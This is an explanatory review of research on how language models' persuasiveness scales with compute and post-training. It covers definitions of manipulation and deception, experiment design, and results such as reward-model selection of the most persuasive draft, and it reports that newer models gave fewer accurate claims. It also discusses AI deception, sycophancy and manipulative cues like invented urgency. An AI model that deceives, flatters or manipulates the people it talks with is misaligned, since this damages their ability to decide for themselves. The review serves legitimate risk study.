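# How the persuasiveness and personalised deception of language models scale with capability

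## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and deception, and how are they measured?

Large language models are computer programs that write text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer them to the public as chatbots, which can argue a case, answer objections and keep going for as long as the other person does. Someone could use this ability to persuade people to get vaccinated or to trick them into giving up their savings. Researchers have therefore run experiments, most of them online and with paid participants, to measure how much these programs can change what people believe and do.

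To forecast whether language models will gain more power over people as they improve, we first have to define "power over people" and "improvement". Researchers have meant several things by each.

### Three kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out definitions that Google DeepMind later used in its own tests. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. A threat of violence fails that condition and counts as coercion. Persuasion covers both honest and dishonest attempts to change beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's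 decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, since a persuader can play on someone's guilt while saying only true things.

Honest and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes rival accounts of it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, alongside the view that no single definition will work. Many writers require manipulation to be hidden from its target, yet most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard to miss. A researcher who requires covertness will therefore leave guilt trips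 out of the count. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes covertness one of four axes, together with incentives, intent and harm. It includes incentives because a system may benefit from changing people even if nobody planned it. A recommender system rewarded for engagement, for instance, gets more reward if its users become more predictable.

Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to a language model, because in ordinary speech deceiving means deliberately causing a false belief, and it is unclear what "deliberately" means for a model. One solution is to define deception by its function. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows from the study of animal behaviour and defines deception as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition still excludes hallucinations,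 which are a model's plain factual errors. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception more broadly, as the systematic production of false beliefs for an end other than the truth, and so includes sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

Functional definitions are workable, but they support only modest conclusions about the model itself. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone. Shkolnikov also distinguishes a model that follows a deceptive script from one that arrives at the strategy independently. When researchers instruct a model to deceive, they therefore measure how well it deceives. Testing whether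 it would deceive unasked requires a different experiment.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. Manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the person ends up better off or is not persuaded. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone might follow sound advice to eat more healthily and develop an eating disorder. As Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Experimenters cannot ethically cause significant harm to test whether a model can, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in.

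Personalisation means giving the model information about an individual so that it can tailor what it says to them. It can be part of either rational persuasion or manipulation. A doctor who fits an argument to the patient is persuading rationally. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in tailoring itself, but they note that it can strengthen manipulation, as when a model directs frightening messages at an anxious person.

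### What "improvement" refers to

A model can be more capable than another in three senses. The first is scale, which usually means the amount of computation used in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. For openly published models, the estimates in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) equal six arithmetic operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of fragments of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and one with 405 billion parameters and the same text takes about fifty times as many. Because the range is so wide, researchers compare scale in tenfold steps.

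In the persuasion experiments, "effective compute" means estimated pre-training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it differently, as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A model trained with half the operations at four times the efficiency would have twice the effective compute by Epoch AI's definition, but half by the definition used in the persuasion experiments.

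Post-training, the second sense, is everything developers do to a model after that first run to shape how it converses and what it aims for. They may train it on examples of good dialogue, teach it to refuse certain requests, or reward it for solving problems. Researchers can also post-train a model specifically to persuade. In one method, the model drafts a dozen or more replies at each turn. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how much each reply would shift the listener's view, and the system sends the reply with the largest predicted shift.

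Finally, model generation is the order in which models are released. A new release combines changes in pre-training, post-training and much else, and not all of these need be increases. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had found it more worthwhile to extend post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 would therefore sit to the right of GPT-4.5 on a plot of persuasiveness against release date, but probably to its left on a plot against training compute.

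If persuasiveness depends on pre-training computation, it should rise with spending on data centres, and the advantage should go to the few organisations that can afford the largest models. If it depends on post-training, a group with a small open model and good data on what changes minds might match them, and forecasts based on computing budgets would not predict this. A trend across generations of publicly available models is consistent with both explanations, so it gives little guidance about the next release unless we know what changed in that model.

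### A standard experiment, with numbers

Most of the experiments share one design. For example, a researcher might test whether a model can raise support for the statement "Tax offices should use chatbots to answer the public's questions". The figures in this example are invented.

The researcher recruits 2,000 adults and asks each to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The average is 45. A computer then randomly assigns 1,000 people to a treatment group and 1,000 to a control group. Random groups this large will be closely alike in age, politics, stubbornness and anything else that might affect the result, so a later difference between them must come from what the researcher did to only one group.

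In some studies, the treatment group reads a static message of perhaps 200 words that the model wrote in advance. In others, they have a live conversation with a model instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed between two and ten exchanges in their political experiments. The control group spends a similar length of time on something else, in this example chatting with the same model about travel. Everyone then rates the statement again. The treatment group now averages 56 and the control group 47.

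The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 56 − 47 = 9 percentage points (pp). It is smaller than the treatment group's 11-point rise because the control group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument. Perhaps a pleasant chat about travel made people warmer towards chatbots. *DeliberationBench* (2026) allowed for this possibility by giving its own control group a conversation about travel, since half of its topics concerned relations between people and chatbots.

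To compare the result with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread. If the SD is 30 points, a 9-point effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30 SD. In a more uniform population with an SD of 20, the same effect is 0.45 SD, so a larger figure in SDs does not always mean that people moved further.

A 9 pp effect also does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or 18 per cent of them by 50. To estimate votes, researchers have to count the people above the midpoint of the scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is about 46 per cent of the control group and 58 per cent of the treatment group, so a 9-point shift on the scale becomes a 12-point shift in the vote. Readers easily confuse the two figures because both are in percentage points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion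 has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports its effects in standard deviations, in points on a five-point scale and as votes on a hypothetical ballot, so readers can see how the measures correspond.

The choice of control group can change the answer more than any of these conversions. The treatment group is the same throughout the table, averaging 56 after the conversation.

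| What the control group did | Its average afterwards | Persuasive effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at a blank page | 45 | 11 pp | 0.37 |
| Chatted with the model about travel | 47 | 9 pp | 0.30 |
| Read cards arguing for the statement | 52 | 4 pp | 0.13 |

Studies use all of these control conditions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with a model about a neutral topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched a video unrelated to politics or saw a blank page, in some cases because a fault stopped another video from loading. Google DeepMind's manipulation study compared the model with static cards that already favoured one side. This is a stricter test because it measures only what the model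 adds to one-sided reading, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that an unusually convincing set of cards will make the model look weak. None of these choices is wrong, but because the baselines differ, the same model behaving the same way may score 11 in one study and 4 in another.

Chance also adds error. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 30, the 9-point effect has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. Adjusting for people's first ratings might reduce that to 1.6, if the first ratings predict the second well. A 1-point difference between two models would still be too small to distinguish from chance, so a serious comparison of many models needs tens of thousands of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 for their political experiments. Dropout can also bias the results. If people who dislike being argued with leave halfway through, the treatment group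 will look more persuaded than it was. A cautious check is to assume that everyone who left kept their original rating and see whether the effect remains.

Even a flawless experiment of this kind measures only the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who have it. Velez and colleagues emphasise this limit because few people may have such a conversation outside a survey. If one person in ten did, the 9-point effect in the example would average 0.9 points across the population.

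### Attitudes, actions and refusals

Rating scales measure attitudes, which are easy to change on a form. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured outcomes including attitude change, intention to act, compliance with a request, and how effective people thought a message was. Perceived effectiveness is the furthest from behaviour, since a reader can admire an argument without acting on it. Some researchers therefore measure what people do with real money. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with expert humans, they let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity and reported the effect in percentage points of that sum, so 1 pp is an extra penny per person on average. They ran this as a separate experiment because a model that shifts opinions may not also shift donations.

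Both kinds of outcome fall under efficacy, which is how much a model changes people. Propensity is how often a model tries to change people, or how often it uses manipulative tactics when it tries. Akbulut and colleagues calculate propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. Propensity serves as a proxy for harm in the process, and efficacy for harm in the outcome. A model could score high on one and low on the other, for example if it often appealed to fear but convinced nobody, or if it changed many minds with accurate facts.

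Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measure only attempts at persuasion. They define an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The model being tested addresses a second language model, which plays the person to be persuaded, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt. Because the test uses no human participants, they can cover subjects that no ethics board would allow with real people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group. They also count refusals separately from replies that engage with the topic without arguing for it.

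Counting refusals separately prevents a serious error. Suppose an older model argues whenever a researcher tells it to and moves people by 6 percentage points (pp). A newer model moves people by 15 pp when it argues, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, and it does so in 60 per cent of conversations. If a refusal moves nobody, the newer model's average is 0.4 × 15 = 6 pp, and a graph of the two models would show no progress. That average is the right figure for predicting how the product affects its users today, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do if someone removed the refusals, which is often what a forecaster wants to know. Discarding the refused conversations does not solve the problem, because refusals may cluster on particular topics or people, leaving participants who no longer match the control group. It is safer to choose topics on which none of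 the models refuses. Half-hearted compliance is harder to detect than outright refusal, because a model whose safeguards make it repetitive and dull will look like a weak persuader in the data.

### What a claim about scaling requires

To claim that persuasiveness scales, a researcher must show that it rises with a stated quantity while everything else that affects it stays fixed. The models must perform the same task, with the same topics, format and length of conversation. They must also face the same kind of audience, because people who start out opposed have more room to move than people who already agree. Ideally, one experiment assigns participants to models at random. The models also need the same instructions, but even identical wording can favour one model over another, so in the political experiments Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion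 strategies. Comparing one laboratory's result from 2023 with another's from 2026 meets none of these conditions.

To measure the effect of pre-training computation on persuasiveness, researchers also have to hold post-training constant. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for open models of very different sizes by giving each the same conversational training on 100,000 example dialogues, so the models differed mainly in size. They could not do this for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, whose developers do not publish their post-training methods. Comparing those models shows which is more persuasive, but not how much of the difference is due to size. A few pairs are easier to interpret, such as the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. These have the same estimated pre-training computation, so a difference in persuasiveness between them points to post-training.

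## Do larger models persuade better?

Two studies come close to meeting these conditions. In both, researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training, randomly assigned people to them and measured how much people's opinions changed. One study used short written messages and the other conversations. Larger models were more persuasive in both, but a tenfold increase in size added only about 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points (pp) to the change in opinion.

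### Single messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models argue for positions on ten American policy issues, including assisted suicide, the electoral college and foreign aid. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. They came from five families (sets of models that one developer builds to a similar design in several sizes). The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that the models would differ mainly in size. For comparison, they added GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the most advanced commercial models of the time.

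Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. About three-quarters of them read one of these messages, 5% read a message written by a human, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 pp. The effect rose linearly with the natural logarithm of the parameter count, by 1.26 pp per unit (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.87). A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 2.9 pp, and a doubling adds 0.9 pp.

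On a curve of this shape, returns diminish sharply. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion parameters and gains 2.9 percentage points. Gaining the next 2.9 points requires another 630 billion, so each added parameter contributes a tenth as much on average.

However, a logarithmic curve keeps rising, only more and more slowly, so it does not by itself support the study's further conclusion that single messages are already almost as persuasive as larger models can make them. Comparisons of particular models provide some of the other evidence needed. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The developers of the two commercial models do not publish their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and found much the same results when they assumed a trillion or more.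 On the fitted curve, going from 7 billion to 300 billion parameters should add about 4.7 pp. The lack of a significant difference could mean that the curve flattens at the top, or it could be due to chance, because only about 350 people read messages from each of the smaller models. When the researchers allowed the curve to bend, the fit did not improve.

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why the larger models' messages were more persuasive. A crude score from 0 to 3 predicted persuasiveness, with one point each for mostly correct English, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict it. Models that averaged 2 or less on the score persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, often wrote text that was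 incoherent or off topic. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score, so if larger models persuade better only because they do what the researcher asked, even larger models would not be more persuasive.

This is a plausible account of why tiny models fail, but weaker evidence about the largest ones. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance or assign coherence at random. The coherence score also rises so closely with model size that it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The score is based on three yes-or-no questions, which are too coarse to distinguish a passable argument from an excellent one, so it would not reflect any advantage among models with full marks. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the explanation as tentative.

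The gain from size also varied across the ten issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp per unit, or about 2 pp per tenfold increase in size. Larger models gained little on affirmative action and much more on veterans' health care, where people were easier to persuade in the first place. The participants leaned liberal and female, which may have inflated all the effects but would probably not change the shape of the curve.

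### Conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues published their much larger study of conversation in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 707 political positions with a language model. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes.

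The researchers first checked that conversation was worth studying separately by having some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. A message by GPT-4o shifted participants' views by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted views by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message for both models. This doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the exchange itself, since seven replies probably contain several times as much text as one short message.

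Hackenburg and colleagues studied the effect of size using 17 models without any special training in persuasion. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, took 7.2 × 10²¹ operations to pre-train. The largest, Grok-3-beta, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 64,000 times as many. The researchers calculated each model's persuasive effect against the control group in the same experiment, then fitted a line relating those effects to the logarithm of compute. They gave each of the three experiments its own baseline so that differences in topics or dates between experiments would not be mistaken for an effect of size.

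Across all 17 models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasiveness (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was almost the same, at 1.58 points, when the researchers assumed that people who dropped out had kept their original opinions. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education made no material difference either.

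The more informative figure comes from the open models, because the researchers had given all of these the same conversational training. Here the gain was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). For the first experiment, the fitted line is

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹).

For the largest Llama model, compute divided by 10²¹ is 36,450, and the logarithm of that is 4.56. The line predicts an effect of 0.43 + 1.83 × 4.56 = 8.78 pp, and the measured effect was 8.70 pp. The table compares all ten open models from that experiment with the line.

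| Model | Pre-training compute (operations) | Measured effect (pp) | Fitted line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen 4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.07 | 3.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 | 4.50 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.89 | 5.05 |
| Llama 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 | 5.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 | 6.13 |
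| Llama 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 | 7.38 |
| Llama 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 | 8.78 |

The line fits well, but the three smallest models all fall below it, which suggests that the true relationship may be a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. A rough calculation supports this. The three smallest models average 2.0 pp. Llama 8B, Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B average 6.3 pp with about forty times the compute, a gain of 4.3 pp. Another fortyfold increase, to Llama 405B, adds only 2.4 pp. When Hackenburg and colleagues formally tested for a bend, a flexible curve predicted the open models' persuasiveness slightly better than a straight line did, but not by enough for them to prefer it.

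The measurements are also noisy. Llama 8B and Llama 405B are a good comparison because they share a family and a training procedure but differ about fiftyfold in compute. The gap in persuasiveness between them works out to 2.0 pp per tenfold increase in compute in the first experiment and 1.3 pp in the second, which used many more topics.

### Developers' own models

Among models post-trained by their developers, which are the ones most people use, the slope was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. These models differ in post-training as well as in size, so the slope mixes the effects of both and doesn't show that size has stopped mattering.

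Individual results show how much this can distort the estimated effect of size. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had identical effects of 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o took an estimated fifteen times the compute. In the third, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o achieved nearly 12 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (about 10.5 pp) and Grok-3-beta (about 9 pp), which took an estimated five and twelve times as much compute, respectively. If a developer gives its best post-training to a mid-sized model that is cheap to run, the slope will look flat even if size helps, whereas reserving it for the largest model will make the slope look too steep.

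The study tested one model, Qwen 72B, with each kind of post-training. It moved people by 6.26 pp after the researchers' standard training and by 8.68 pp in its developer's chat version. Pre-training was the same, so the difference of 2.4 pp comes from post-training. At 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a model would need about twenty times the compute to gain as much. Post-training had seemed less important for single messages. In a pilot for the earlier study, with 2,325 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between four versions of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, three post-trained on different public datasets and one post-trained by its developer, Meta.

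The developers' models also cover a narrower range of compute than the full set, and the compute figures for the commercial ones are outside estimates. The figure for GPT-4.5, for instance, is based on reports that OpenAI used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. With so few models and such uncertain sizes, the data are compatible with both a slope near zero and a slope of 1.8 pp. They don't establish how much size matters at the frontier, and they aren't a good reason to set aside the clearer result from the open models.

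### What ten or a hundred times the compute would predict

The line rises by 1.59 pp for every tenfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues extrapolate it from 10.6 pp, which they take as the persuasive effect of frontier models at the time. Ten times the compute would bring the effect to about 12.2 pp. A hundred times would add 3.19 pp (twice the unrounded slope), for a total of about 13.8 pp. The table gives the intervals and the same projections for the other two slopes.

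| Slope taken from | Ten times the compute | A hundred times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | +1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) | +3.19 pp (2.14 to 4.26) |
| Open models with the same post-training | +1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) | +3.66 pp (2.84 to 4.50) |
| Models with developers' own post-training | +0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) | +0.64 pp (−2.36 to 3.70) |

At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 pp would take 10.6 ÷ 1.59 = 6.7 such increases, or nearly five million times the compute. In its summary, *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, describes the gains from size as modest next to those from post-training.

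The intervals in the table understate our uncertainty. They include uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not about whether the trend stays straight well past the largest model in the data. If the slight flattening among the open models is real, the true gains will be smaller than the table shows.

The prediction also assumes that post-training stays the same on average, which seems unlikely. The two versions of GPT-4o, which have the same estimated pre-training compute, differed by 3.5 pp when compared across all conditions of the third experiment. Seven months of changes by OpenAI therefore made more difference than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

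The calculation also does not account for better algorithms. It counts only operations, but a developer with more efficient algorithms could build a more capable model using the same number of operations. The slope therefore does not apply to effective compute in Epoch AI's sense.

### Why size might matter for longer in conversation

Any model that writes clear English and keeps to the point can write an adequate 200-word message, so extra ability makes little difference. In a conversation, the model has to keep track of what the person said earlier, understand their objections and find facts that answer them. A larger model may keep improving at this long after its short essays have stopped getting more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this possibility in the single-message study, and suggest in the conversation study that model size could matter more in conversation.

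The slope was 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters for single messages, and 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute for the open models in conversation. For models trained on the same amount of text, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute. On that basis, single messages gained more from size, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The likely reason is that the single-message study included much smaller models, some of which could barely write, and their low scores made the overall slope steeper.

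A fairer test compares only models that can write coherently, and there the evidence leans towards the theory. In conversation, the effect rose from 5.4 pp for Qwen 7B to 8.7 pp for Llama 405B. In single messages, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of Qwen 7B from that of Claude 3 Opus. But these results come from different countries, topics and models. Basic competence may also explain part of the slope in conversation, since the smallest Qwen, which moved people by only 1.2 pp, probably struggled to hold a conversation.

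To settle this, researchers would have to test small and large models in both formats in the same experiment. The conversation study tested both formats only with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and in separate experiments. Conversation added 0.7 pp more for GPT-4.5, the larger model, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±1.8 pp.

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in 2026, they limited the AI in one condition to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, although the conversations lasted as many turns as before. Persuasiveness evidently depends a great deal on how much material a model can deliver. Small models can also write long replies quickly, so a larger model would gain an advantage only if its replies contained more relevant facts or better arguments.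 This fits with the conversation study, where conditions with more fact-checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the largest models in both studies, some of them several times. The single-message study stopped at GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in May 2024, and the conversation study at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta in May 2025. Two large studies from 2026 measured the effects of later models on people, but neither extends the curve of persuasiveness against model size, because neither varied size and the developers do not disclose it.

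*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tests seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in conversations with 19,145 participants about immigration and the minimum wage. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least. The study concludes that recent gains in general ability have substantially increased persuasiveness, but its design cannot establish this because the models come from four companies and differ in training as well as in ability. Grok 4 also fits the conclusion poorly. Its developer, xAI, reported a score of 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from a few months earlier. Yet Grok 4 came last of the four models in the second of the study's two experiments.

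The comparison with expert humans by Hackenburg and colleagues included even newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in British political conversations much like those of the *Science* study. These models all followed the same information-heavy strategy on ten topics, whereas the earlier models had used eight strategies across hundreds of topics. Because of these differences, the newer models' results would not belong on the earlier models' trend line even if their compute were known.

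*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) does compare models of different sizes, but the listeners are also language models. Larger models were more persuasive on average than smaller ones from the same family. Most of that advantage came from groups made up of a single model, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at mixed groups. In mixed groups of Gemma or Llama models, the smaller models had at least as much influence as the larger ones, while small Qwen models had little influence on large ones. Smaller models' arguments also backfired more often, leaving the listener more committed to its original answer, possibly because their reasons were poor. These results cannot fill the gap in the human data, but they suggest that the benefit of size may depend on the listener as well as the persuader.

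## What raises persuasiveness besides size, and does it lower accuracy?

GPT-4o became 3.5 percentage points (pp) more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025, evidently because of post-training, not size. In transcripts from the conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the newer version made about three times as many factual claims per conversation as the older one, and a smaller share of them were accurate. The researchers also varied training and instructions themselves, and the changes that raised persuasiveness usually also raised the number of claims and often lowered accuracy somewhat.

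### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion-specific post-training on a small and a large Llama model. In the first, they trained the model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, a reward model chose each reply from at least 12 drafts (20 in the last experiment). The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations with participants to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would be.

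| Post-training | Effect of Llama 8B (pp) | Effect of Llama 405B (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversational training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| With imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| With the reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| With both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model raised persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points, while imitation added 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps the successful conversations were poor examples to copy, since a person's view can shift a lot just because they are easy to persuade. A reward model that predicts how much a view will change can learn from weak conversations as well as strong ones.

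With the reward model, Llama 8B matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people's views by 8.6 pp in the same experiment. It also beat the ordinary Llama 405B, which took about fifty times as much compute. The small model could evidently write persuasive replies some of the time, and choosing the best of a dozen drafts removed many of the weak ones. Choosing among drafts helps only if they differ. The reward model added only 0.63 pp on average to the persuasiveness of commercial models, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because those models' drafts were too alike to leave much choice.

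Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the experiment does not quite demonstrate it. The system as a whole was not small, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that scored a dozen drafts at every turn. The system also depended on tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. However, the researchers regard their gain as a lower bound, because the reward model chose only among replies that followed the same persuasion strategy, even when another strategy would have worked better.

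### Eight ways to instruct a model

Anyone can change a model's instructions, so the comparison of strategies matters to many more users. The table compares the eight randomly assigned strategies, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. The last two columns cover only the final experiment, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| Strategy | What the model should do | Effect against plain request, all experiments (pp) | Effect against plain request, final experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, final experiment |
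|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any, all or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Plain request | Be persuasive | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
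| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

On average, the information strategy moved people by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the plain request, which moved them by 8.3. But on the ten issues in the first round of conversations, the debate strategy did slightly better than information, though the gap could be due to chance.

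The poor result for deep canvassing is surprising, because human canvassers have used it to change attitudes durably. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these strategies as language models carry them out. People may not feel that a program is listening to them, and they may discount its personal stories. A short online chat also leaves little time to argue after listening. The models did seem to follow their instructions. In GPT-4o's ratings of 1,000 conversations, the assigned strategy was the most prominent one for each instruction, though no humans checked those ratings.

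Models also rely on information when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations, such as requests for advice, and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations. The models relied heavily on logic and quantitative evidence, though they used more emotional strategies when the subject was mental health. Instructing models to use facts therefore strengthens a tendency they already have.

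### Does the number of claims explain the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They measure this as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

When the researchers compared the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages apply to differences between conditions, such as the model or instruction used, not to differences between people. Most of the variation in whether individuals changed their minds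 has nothing to do with the condition they were in.

Under the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 17 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version. The slope of 0.30 pp per claim predicts a persuasive advantage of 5.1 pp, close to the measured 5.0 pp. Under the other strategies, the newer version made 6.5 more claims, which predicts 1.9 pp of the measured 3.3 pp advantage.

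The number of claims explains other results poorly. With the reward model, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which predicts a gain of about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. Most of the benefit must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as their relevance or the way the model presented them. In the final experiment, the social norms strategy produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain request but was less persuasive. Perhaps claims about how many people hold an opinion give a listener little reason to share it. Grok-3 made more claims than any other model in that experiment, yet GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were both more persuasive.

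Part of the problem may be that counting treats a decisive fact and a trivial one as equal. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, and found much the same pattern. The reward model's gain seems easier to explain on this measure. The model raised the ratings by 3.3 points out of 100, which would account for 1.3 pp of its gain at 0.40 pp of persuasion per point. But people may say they learned a lot because they changed their minds, so these ratings are weaker evidence about causes.

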